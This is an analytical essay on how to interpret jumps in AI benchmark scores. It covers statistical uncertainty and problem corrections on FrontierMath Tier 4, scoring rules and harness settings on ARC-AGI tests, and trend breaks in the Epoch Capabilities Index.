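Near zero, a small test has trouble distinguishing weak models from slightly better ones. If a model's success rate is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ problems is

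$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The original version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had 48 scored problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports scores on that version of 19% ± 6 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 2% ± 2 for xAI's Grok 4. Each margin is one standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance.

A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors in each direction. For Grok 4, that would be −2% to 6%. A success rate can't be negative, so near zero it is better to calculate the interval directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. One success in 48 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%. A model that solves none of the 48 could still have a true rate of up to about 6%.

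A model can improve a lot while its score stays near zero. A model that solves 1% of such problems has a 62% chance of scoring zero on a 48-problem test. Improving from 1% to 6% adds 1.8 in log-odds, as much as improving from 50% to 86%, but it adds only two or three correct answers on average. Technical failures can change the score by just as much. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4, 8 of the 48 problems ran into network errors or timeouts, and most of those counted as wrong.

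These intervals treat the problems as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, which makes sense for estimating how good a model is at research-level mathematics. If the question is only whether it can solve these particular 48 problems, the relevant uncertainty is how much its results vary from run to run.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 at face value

The best-known scores on Tier 4 look like this:

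| Date | System | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | −2.9 |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | −0.1 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The two rises are similar in percentage points, at 43 and 50, but the earlier one took ten months and the later one took four. In log-odds, the rate of progress more than tripled, from about 0.29 to about 0.94 per month. If every problem were equally hard, steady improvement would have produced a straight line on a log-odds scale. Taken at face value, the table therefore shows a real acceleration that the logistic curve can't explain.

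The problems aren't all equally hard, however. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, including 11 of the 13 that models had solved before. If every problem had been equally hard for every model, about four would have matched by chance. Problems that are easy for one model therefore tend to be easy for others. Since the scores rose across a range of difficulties, the log-odds probably understate how much the models improved.

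But the three scores also come from two versions of the test and from different test conditions.

### How wrong answers hid progress

Early human reviews suggested that about one FrontierMath problem in 20 needed a correction, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on the website of the consultancy Digital Applied. Epoch AI later used AI systems to help check the problems. On May 11, 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human reviewers went through the results, Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

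A test can score a correct answer as wrong because of a grading error. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI discovered that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. After regrading, GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 received credit for it.

If a share $w$ of the problems can't be scored correctly, a model that would solve a share $t$ of a sound test gets only

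$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,t$$

In the worst case, all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 scored ones and no model could get credit for any of them, so the highest possible score would have been 29 out of 48, or 60%. A model that would have solved 5% of a sound test would have scored 3%, a loss of two percentage points, while one that would have solved 90% would have scored 54%, a loss of 36. The errors therefore had little effect on scores while models were weak but lowered them more as models improved, and by the time Epoch AI fixed the errors, they were hiding much of the best models' progress.

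Two systems have scores on both versions:

| System | Original version | Corrected version | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% | +1.6 |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% | +1.2 |

These figures are approximate and come from Digital Applied, which took the scores on the corrected version from another website, LM Council. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, for instance, gives about 75% for GPT-5.5, a difference of roughly one problem. Digital Applied doesn't say whether anyone ran the systems again or only regraded their old answers.

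The corrected version has 43 Tier 4 problems, but only 41 count toward the score because the other two are public. Each one is therefore worth 2.4 points. The AI co-mathematician went from 23 correct answers out of 48 to 31 out of 41. If it had solved none of the removed problems, removing them would have raised its score to 56% with no new correct answers. The other 20 points would come from eight more correct answers, which is plausible given that 12 problems were corrected.

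The correction doesn't fully account for GPT-5.5's rise. The model solved 17 problems on the original version. Even if it failed all 12 faulty problems before the correction and solved them all afterwards, it would have reached only 29 out of 41, or 71%. That is close to its actual score, but a model that missed about a quarter of the test is unlikely to have solved every corrected problem. Some of the rise probably came from chance or different settings.

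Still, most of the 28-to-37-point rise occurred without a new model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. But the gaps between systems changed. The AI co-mathematician's lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from about 13 points on the original version to 3 on the corrected one.

### Different tools and different budgets

The 48% in May 2026 also depended on unusual test conditions. The AI co-mathematician is a group of AI agents that divide up a problem, search the literature, write programs and review each other's work. It ran outside Epoch AI's standard harness, with its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test.

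Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system's main model, scored 19% on the same problems. The difference between that and the system's 48% is 1.4 in log-odds, about as much as the correction added. It came from the extra tools, agents and computing time, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the underlying model was improving. The larger system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but failed on two that others had solved.

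Epoch AI also changed its standard test conditions. In November 2025, it raised the token budget tenfold, to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, because models were running out more often. It then retested several recent models, but the launch scores from July were measured with the smaller budget. Some later records came from manual runs. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI entered the problems on the ChatGPT website because its usual software kept timing out. That run raised the record from 19% to 31%, but because the setup was different, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the model alone.

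Access to the problems could also inflate scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If training on the shared problems had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on those, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of them and 50% of the held-back problems. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports scores of 25% and 55%, with no statistically significant difference between them.

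These results are evidence against a large benefit from access. They don't rule out a small one, because the problems that Epoch AI kept back may be easier. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra, but that model scored 97.6%, missing only one problem out of 41, so its scores on the two groups can't differ much.

### Is the last rise really the steepest?

GPT-5.5 is a better middle point for the comparison than the AI co-mathematician. The Decoder reports that it ran in Epoch AI's standard harness, and its score on the corrected version is directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's. The launch score needs an adjustment because it comes from the original version, which contained errors. If those errors had capped scores at 60%, a score of 5% would correspond to about 8% on a test without errors, or −2.4 in log-odds.

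| Middle point | Log-odds per month before | Log-odds per month after |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician, original version | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| AI co-mathematician, corrected version | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5, corrected version | 0.38 | 0.54 |

On the original figures, progress became more than three times as fast. On the corrected figures, it became 1.8 times as fast, or 1.4 times as fast including GPT-5.5, whose original score dates from April 2026.

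Even that smaller acceleration depends on very few problems. If GPT-6 Astra had missed two problems instead of one, progress after April would have been 0.40 per month, almost the same as before. Near 100%, as near zero, small differences in score become large differences in log-odds. A score of 39 out of 41 is 3.0 in log-odds, 40 out of 41 is 3.7, and a perfect score has no finite value. One leaderboard already lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol, from a run by Epoch AI on September 29. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from about 87% to 99.9%, or from 1.9 to 7.4 in log-odds.

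The overall improvement is much larger than any of these uncertainties. The log-odds of solving a problem rose from −2.4 to 3.7 in 14 months, which means the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grew more than 400-fold. The correction and the change in test conditions affect when that improvement appears to have happened. After accounting for both, the Tier 4 scores no longer give strong evidence that improvement suddenly sped up in the summer of 2026.

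## What explains the jumps on the ARC-AGI tests?

The puzzles in the three ARC-AGI tests need no specialist knowledge, but language models at first scored close to zero on each test. Scores later rose quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, models took four years to get from 0% to 5%, then reached 76% later the same year. On ARC-AGI-2, the record went from 3% in spring 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, it went from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, or to 99.9% with different software around the same model.

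### Whole grids and two attempts

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, producing an output of up to 30 by 30 cells. It gets two attempts per test grid, and an attempt counts only if every cell is correct.

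ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and uses the same format with harder rules. People take about 300 seconds per task instead of 30 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Chollet co-founded the foundation, usually called ARC Prize, which runs all three tests.

A second attempt can at most double a score, for example from 5% to almost 10%, so it explains very little of jumps such as the one from 5% to 76%.

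Whole-grid scoring could hide more progress, since it requires an exact match on a long answer. If errors in different cells were independent, a model that gets 98% of cells right would complete only 13% of 100-cell grids. The real effect is probably smaller, because errors tend to occur together. A model that has found the rule will usually get nearly all the cells right, and one that has the wrong rule will get many wrong, so a grid probably involves far fewer separate decisions than cells.

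Rescoring old outputs by the share of correct cells would help check whether the jumps come from scoring whole grids. It would be fairer to count only the cells that should change, because otherwise a model that copies the input would score 94% on a puzzle where 6 cells out of 100 change. ARC Prize's headline scores all use whole grids, so the best available evidence comes from comparing different systems under that scoring rule.

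### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI with six samples per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) contrasts this with GPT-4o, which had scored 5% earlier that year without such reasoning. With 1,024 samples per task and about 172 times as much computation, o3 reached 87.5%.

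OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. This wasn't cheating, because ARC Prize provides those tasks for training and the hidden ones follow different rules. But it means that the comparison with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored lower on ARC-AGI-1, with 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

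The rise is also less abrupt when specialized systems are included. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest, the best score on the private tasks was 53.5%. That system used test-time training, in which a network trains further on each puzzle's examples before answering it. Contest entries had tight limits on computation and were tested on a different hidden set from o3, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests o3 was some 20 points ahead of the best existing system, rather than 70.

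Even so, language models' jump on ARC-AGI-1 looks like the effect of a new method, although part of that method is to use far more computation on each task. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models as of March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without reasoning. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain why models that reason do better, because the same rule applies to both kinds. If the rule had only been hiding steady gains from larger models and more training data, those gains should be visible by now without reasoning.

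ARC Prize (2025) describes success on ARC-AGI-1 as a "binary" sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. On this view, the test indicates whether a system has the ability but not how much of it, so a jump in scores would be expected. Results from two very small networks make this view harder to accept. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and that CompressARC, with 76,000, scored 20% after training from scratch on one puzzle at a time. Neither is a general reasoner, so a system can get a moderate score on the test without being one.

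### ARC-AGI-2 with the gaps filled in

The record on ARC-AGI-2 looks like a single leap if one compares only spring 2025 with February 2026. Several systems scored in between:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the yearly contest | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
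| February 2026 | Best model | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | Best model | 92.5% |

NVARC's score comes from a separate private set, and its system cost only $0.20 per task. The company Poetiq used the same Gemini model as Google but added software that makes the model repeatedly check and revise its solutions. This raised the score by 23 points and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task.

With these results included, the scores rise steeply but not in a single jump. In log-odds, they rose by 3.6 over roughly six months (from 3% to 54%) and then by 1.5 over roughly three (from 54% to 84.6%), so the pace hardly changed. Without Poetiq's result, the pace nearly doubles over the winter, because Gemini 3 Pro scored only 31% on its own. Which comparison is better depends on how much the February model checked and revised its work internally. Chollet and colleagues expected AI companies to build general versions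 of such harnesses into their own systems. If that happened, the February model should be compared with Gemini plus Poetiq's harness, which makes the progress look steady.

### Practice on the format

A model can also score higher because it is familiar with this type of puzzle. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by keeping the scored tasks hidden and giving every task its own rule. But a developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles in the same format, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model may have practiced something that closely resembles a hidden task.

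*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. The evidence comes from a test in which ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as plain numbers, without naming the benchmark or assigning colors to the numbers. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the convention in published ARC tasks.

This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that helped. The public tasks have been online since 2019, so a model could have picked up the color code from ordinary web text. NVARC's result is better evidence that practice raises scores. The team trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles and came within 7 points of Gemini 3 Pro, a leading general-purpose model. The hidden tasks still required NVARC's system to apply rules it hadn't been given, so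 its 24% reflects a real skill, but a narrower one than the test is supposed to measure.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its contest. The semi-private and private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

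A model loses points for every action beyond the number that a person needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for a completed level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. An unfinished level earns nothing. A game's score is the average over its levels, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. The final score is the average over all games.

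| Model's actions compared with the human's | Credit for the level |
|---|---|
| 5 times as many | 4% |
| 4 times | 6% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 1.25 times | 64% |
| Equal | 100% |

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human, to save money.

Squaring makes improvement look faster. Suppose one model completes the first three levels of a six-level game with twice the human's actions, and its successor completes all six with 1.25 times the human's actions. The second model has completed twice as many levels and needs about 38% fewer actions per level. Its score is 64%, while the first model's is

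$$\frac{1+2+3}{1+2+3+4+5+6}\times 25\% \approx 7\%$$

That ninefold increase looks more dramatic than either of the changes behind it. The rule also magnifies errors in the human baseline. If $h$ is 20% too low, a model loses 36% of the credit it should get. In *momom2's Shortform*, an online forum thread, momom2 objects that the baseline may be close to the best possible play on one level and far from it on another.

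But the squaring can't account for the overall rise. Every completed level earns at least 4%, because the cut-off stops a model that needs more than five times the human's actions. A model that scored 0.5% must therefore have completed at most 12.5% of the levels, and one that scored 62.7% must have completed at least 62.7%, with later levels counted more heavily. If ARC Prize ignored efficiency and gave full credit for every completed level, the best score would still have risen from at most 12.5% to at least 62.7%. This assumes that the cut-off and the score use the same count of human actions, which may be only approximately true.

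### A new baseline and a new leader

In April 2026, a few weeks after launch, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best person on each level to the median person and raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck affected the old baseline too much, because on at least one level an early blind choice decided whether a player could still match it. The old limit was also a problem because someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would end up below 100% overall.

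The two versions of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper rank the launch models differently:

| Model | March version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, and the new baseline can't be the only reason. The median person never needs fewer actions than the second-best one, so changing the baseline can't lower a given run's score, and neither can raising the limit. Yet GPT-5.4's score fell, so ARC Prize either ran the models again or changed some other part of the calculation. It may have changed the number of levels it averages over, for instance, since the March formula uses five although every game has at least six.

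The ranking means little. Level 1 carries 1/21 of the weight in a six-level game, so completing it at human pace in one of the 55 games adds about 0.09 points to the total. Opus 4.6's total score is equivalent to completing about six of these first levels at that pace.

### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The company's researchers found this puzzlingly low and examined the runs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

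OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and had the model summarize old material (compaction) instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. Both tests used the same model weights, so a difference between models can't explain the 25-point gain.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs. The Decoder also says ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features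 Anthropic's interface already had. That would weaken the comparison between Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had just set a record of 30.2%.

ARC Prize tested the next OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the two setups the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter, which also preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. On September 3, it published these results for the semi-private games:

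| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

Under the Standard harness, increasing reasoning effort from medium to maximum raised the score by 24 points. Under the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. A plausible explanation is that under the Standard harness, the model spends much of the extra reasoning reconstructing what it had already worked out. More effort also made the Standard runs cheaper, because Astra solved the games in fewer actions.

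### Separating the model from the harness

The comparison that spread most widely was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. As TNW points out, those figures come from different harnesses. Arranging the scores at maximum effort by model and harness gives a clearer picture:

| Model and games | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | no comparable score |
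| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With reasoning discarded, the new model, Astra, scored 55 points higher than the older model on the same games. With reasoning kept, it led by 60 points, even though it played harder games. About 55 points of the reported 92-point jump, from 7.8% to 99.9%, therefore remain when the harness stays the same, and the other 37 come from switching Astra to the Provider Adapter. The change of harness inflated the reported jump, but the gap between the two models is very large whether reasoning is kept or discarded.

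The launch scores in March seem to have come from the same design as the Standard harness, although ARC Prize didn't use that name then. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a setup with no tools and a short prompt, which told the model that it was playing a game and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* and OpenAI's account of the July runs describe the Standard harness in similar terms. Details such as the length of the record may have changed, but a small change of that kind is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

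### How much a custom harness can add

Some harnesses add much more than memory. Before launch, ARC Prize had researchers build general harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on other games. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% both with and without that harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores with such harnesses mostly reflect the work people put into them, and kept those scores off the official leaderboard.

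*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported more consistent results. Its harness has the model write a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, searches for a plan inside the program, and carries out the plan until a prediction fails. Moves simulated in the program don't count as actions. On the 25 public games, four configurations of Claude and GPT models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with ARC Prize's basic harness, between 45% and 62% with ordinary programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema.

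Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time and running Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The full system scored 72.9%. The score dropped to 52.4% without the check during play, and to 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose instead of a program. How the model recorded and tested what it had learned therefore had a large effect on its score.

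Sol and the other models in this study already had part of the necessary ability, and ARC Prize's basic harness hid it. But Schema also supplies a procedure for investigating unknown games, and ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test whether a model can come up with such a procedure itself. According to ARC Prize, Astra, without being told to, wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. If so, part of Astra's gain comes from doing for itself what other models needed a harness to do.

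Results on public games should also be read separately from results on other games. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) reports that his system, which runs an open model on one graphics processor, scored about 59% to 63% on the public games but 16.53 on the hidden contest games. The hidden games are harder, and the contest's nine-hour limit may explain some of the gap. TNW mentions an Nvidia harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but the 30.2% comes from semi-private games, and Banwait lists Nvidia's result as self-reported on public games.

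Banwait also questions whether the basic setup tests reasoning at all, because models receive the grid as text while people see a picture. In a single trial on the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it got the grid as numbers, and finished in 12 to 24 when it got an image. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view, because the Duke harness reached 97.1% using the same text format. The two findings can both be true if a good strategy makes up for an awkward format that would otherwise cause a model to waste most of its actions. One trial on one level can't show how much the text format contributed to the low launch scores.

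### Better than which humans?

Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. That figure must cover either the Provider Adapter runs or only the levels Astra completed, since a model that beat the median on 96% of all levels would score higher than 62.7%.

That median is also demanding, because it includes only people who completed the level. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, usually out of ten or so. Its records for the public games show 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. By that measure, Astra did better than a typical person, even under the Standard harness and on harder games.

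ARC-AGI-2 has the same ambiguity. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nine or ten people on average attempted each task, and a task counted as solvable if two of them solved at least part of it. The author puts the human baseline nearer 50%. By that estimate, the model's score of 84.6% was well above the human baseline, but a reader who takes "100% solvable" as the human score would think the model was still behind.

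### Did developers train for these games?

Astra appeared more than five months after ARC Prize published 25 sample games, and more than a year after the first previews. Its developer would have had time to generate thousands of similar games and train on them. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to exclude systems trained this way, but it tests commercial models through their public interface and can't inspect what they were trained on.

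Specialized methods can raise scores in this format. The winner of a preview contest in summer 2025 was a small image-processing network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games and completed 18 levels, mostly by trying very many actions. The contest used different games from the launch, so the scores aren't comparable, but the result shows that progress in these games doesn't always require much understanding.

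The best protection against training for the test is that the hidden games differ from the public ones. Practice on the public games would teach a model about colored grids, levels and controls, but many of the rules of the hidden games would still be new. Practice could also teach a general habit of experimenting before acting. Whether that counts as training for the test or as learning the ability the test measures is partly a matter of definition. Trying the model on games in a different format would show how widely the habit applies.

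DiG-bench, which Zeng and colleagues released in August 2026, provides some evidence of this kind. As in ARC-AGI-3, players must discover hidden rules, but the games consist of short strings of text. Its developers reported that the strongest model they tried won 71.4% of the games. With a basic harness and maximum effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games, or 90%. On the two hardest of the seven tiers, Astra scored 67%, up from an earlier best of 40%. In log-odds, the overall rise on DiG-bench is about 1.3, close to the rise of 1.4 from Opus 5 to Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that Astra's gain carries over to other games of discovery. The evidence is thin, because four games account for nearly all of the overall difference, and the earlier result may include games that aren't public.

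### How ARC Prize and its critics read the result

ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but doesn't claim that it has human-level general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy are more critical. TNW quotes their term "benchmaxxing" for repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. That criticism applies more to OpenAI's publicity, which led with the highest figure, than to the test itself. ARC Prize ran both harnesses and published the scores for each level of effort. Under the Provider Adapter, the scores were all between 96.7% and 99.9%, so choosing the best run added about three points at most.

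Whether the rise looks like a "step-function change" also depends on which models one compares. Astra doubled the previous record, Opus 5's 30.2% in July, in about six weeks. The rise looks steeper among OpenAI's own models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%, and Sol and Astra followed with 7.8% and 62.7%. The step from Sol to Astra is much larger in percentage points than the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but the two are the same size in log-odds, at 3.0 each. Log-odds are an imperfect fit because the score combines completed levels with squared efficiency and isn't a simple success rate. Still, the comparison suggests that the gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol may have been just as large, even though it left the score in single digits and attracted far less attention.

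## Do measures of general ability show a break when benchmarks jump?

If a jump on one test reflects a sudden gain in general ability, results on other tests should break from their trends at about the same time. Two measures are broad enough to check this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. The time horizon, from the evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Progress on both sped up in 2024. But during the jumps on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, the ECI kept rising at nearly its earlier rate, and METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the time horizon reliably.

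### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Models from different years have rarely taken the same tests, so a direct comparison of their scores is usually impossible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the tests through models that took several of them. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows the logistic formula of item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single problems:

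$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which determines how fast scores rise around 50%.

Suppose both slopes are 1, and an older model scores 90% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one. In log-odds, those scores are 2.2 and −2.9, so the hard test is 5.1 units harder. A newer model that scores 60% on the hard test, or 0.4 in log-odds, is about 3.3 units ahead of the older one, even if it has no score on the easy test. Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes for 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

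Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A score of 150 is meaningful only relative to other scores, but the choice of anchors doesn't affect whether progress was faster in one period than in another.

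The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force progress to follow a straight line over time. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The trends below come from the earlier method.

### Steady on the index, sudden on the test

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. GPT-5 held the record in August 2025 with 150, and Claude Fable 5 held it in June 2026 with 162.5. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, so the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year.

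Epoch AI fitted its trend line to models released before Astra. Extending the line to September 3, 2026 gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for a new record. Astra scored only about two points above the trend, although it had doubled the record on ARC-AGI-3 and solved all but one of the scored problems on FrontierMath Tier 4.

A benchmark score can jump while general ability rises steadily if the benchmark has a steep slope. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. The two are equally difficult, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that is 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

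Tier 4 appears to be steeper still. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. Their ECI scores are 8.7 points apart. The slope is at least 0.38 if both models took the same version of the test, but it could be nearer 0.3 if Opus 4.5 took the original version, which had faulty problems. With a slope of 0.35, the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra is enough to raise a score from 5% to 95%.

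So a steady rise in the index can account for almost the whole jump on Tier 4. However, this is a consistency check and not independent proof, because the index includes FrontierMath and the first two ARC-AGI tests, as Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows.

### Steps and changes of slope

A trend can break in two ways. It can have a step, where ability jumps and then keeps improving at the old rate, or a change of slope, where ability improves faster from then on without a jump.

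AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden progress in the history of technology, measures a step by how long the old trend would have taken to produce it:

$$\text{years gained} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{value predicted by the earlier trend}}{\text{earlier rate of progress per year}}$$

Before reasoning models, the ECI trend rose by 6.4 points a year. It stood at about 132.6 in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6. The extra 4 points equaled about seven and a half months of earlier progress. By the same measure, Astra's lead over the newer, faster trend equaled about six weeks of progress.

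Even the step in 2024 is uncertain if one looks only at the first model, o1-mini, which scored within the 90% prediction interval for a new record without reasoning (about 127 to 138). But three months later, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, above the upper limit of about 139 at that time.

The change in slope soon mattered more than the step. The reasoning trend line started 4.7 points above the other line, and the gap then widened by almost 8 points a year. After about seven months, the faster rate had added as much to the gap as the step.

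The years-gained measure depends on the scale, because it assumes the earlier trend was a straight line. On ARC-AGI-3, the record rose from 0.5% in March to 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September. Astra gained three or four months of progress at once when scores are measured in percentage points, but it was almost exactly on trend in log-odds.

### How few points can mislead a test for a break

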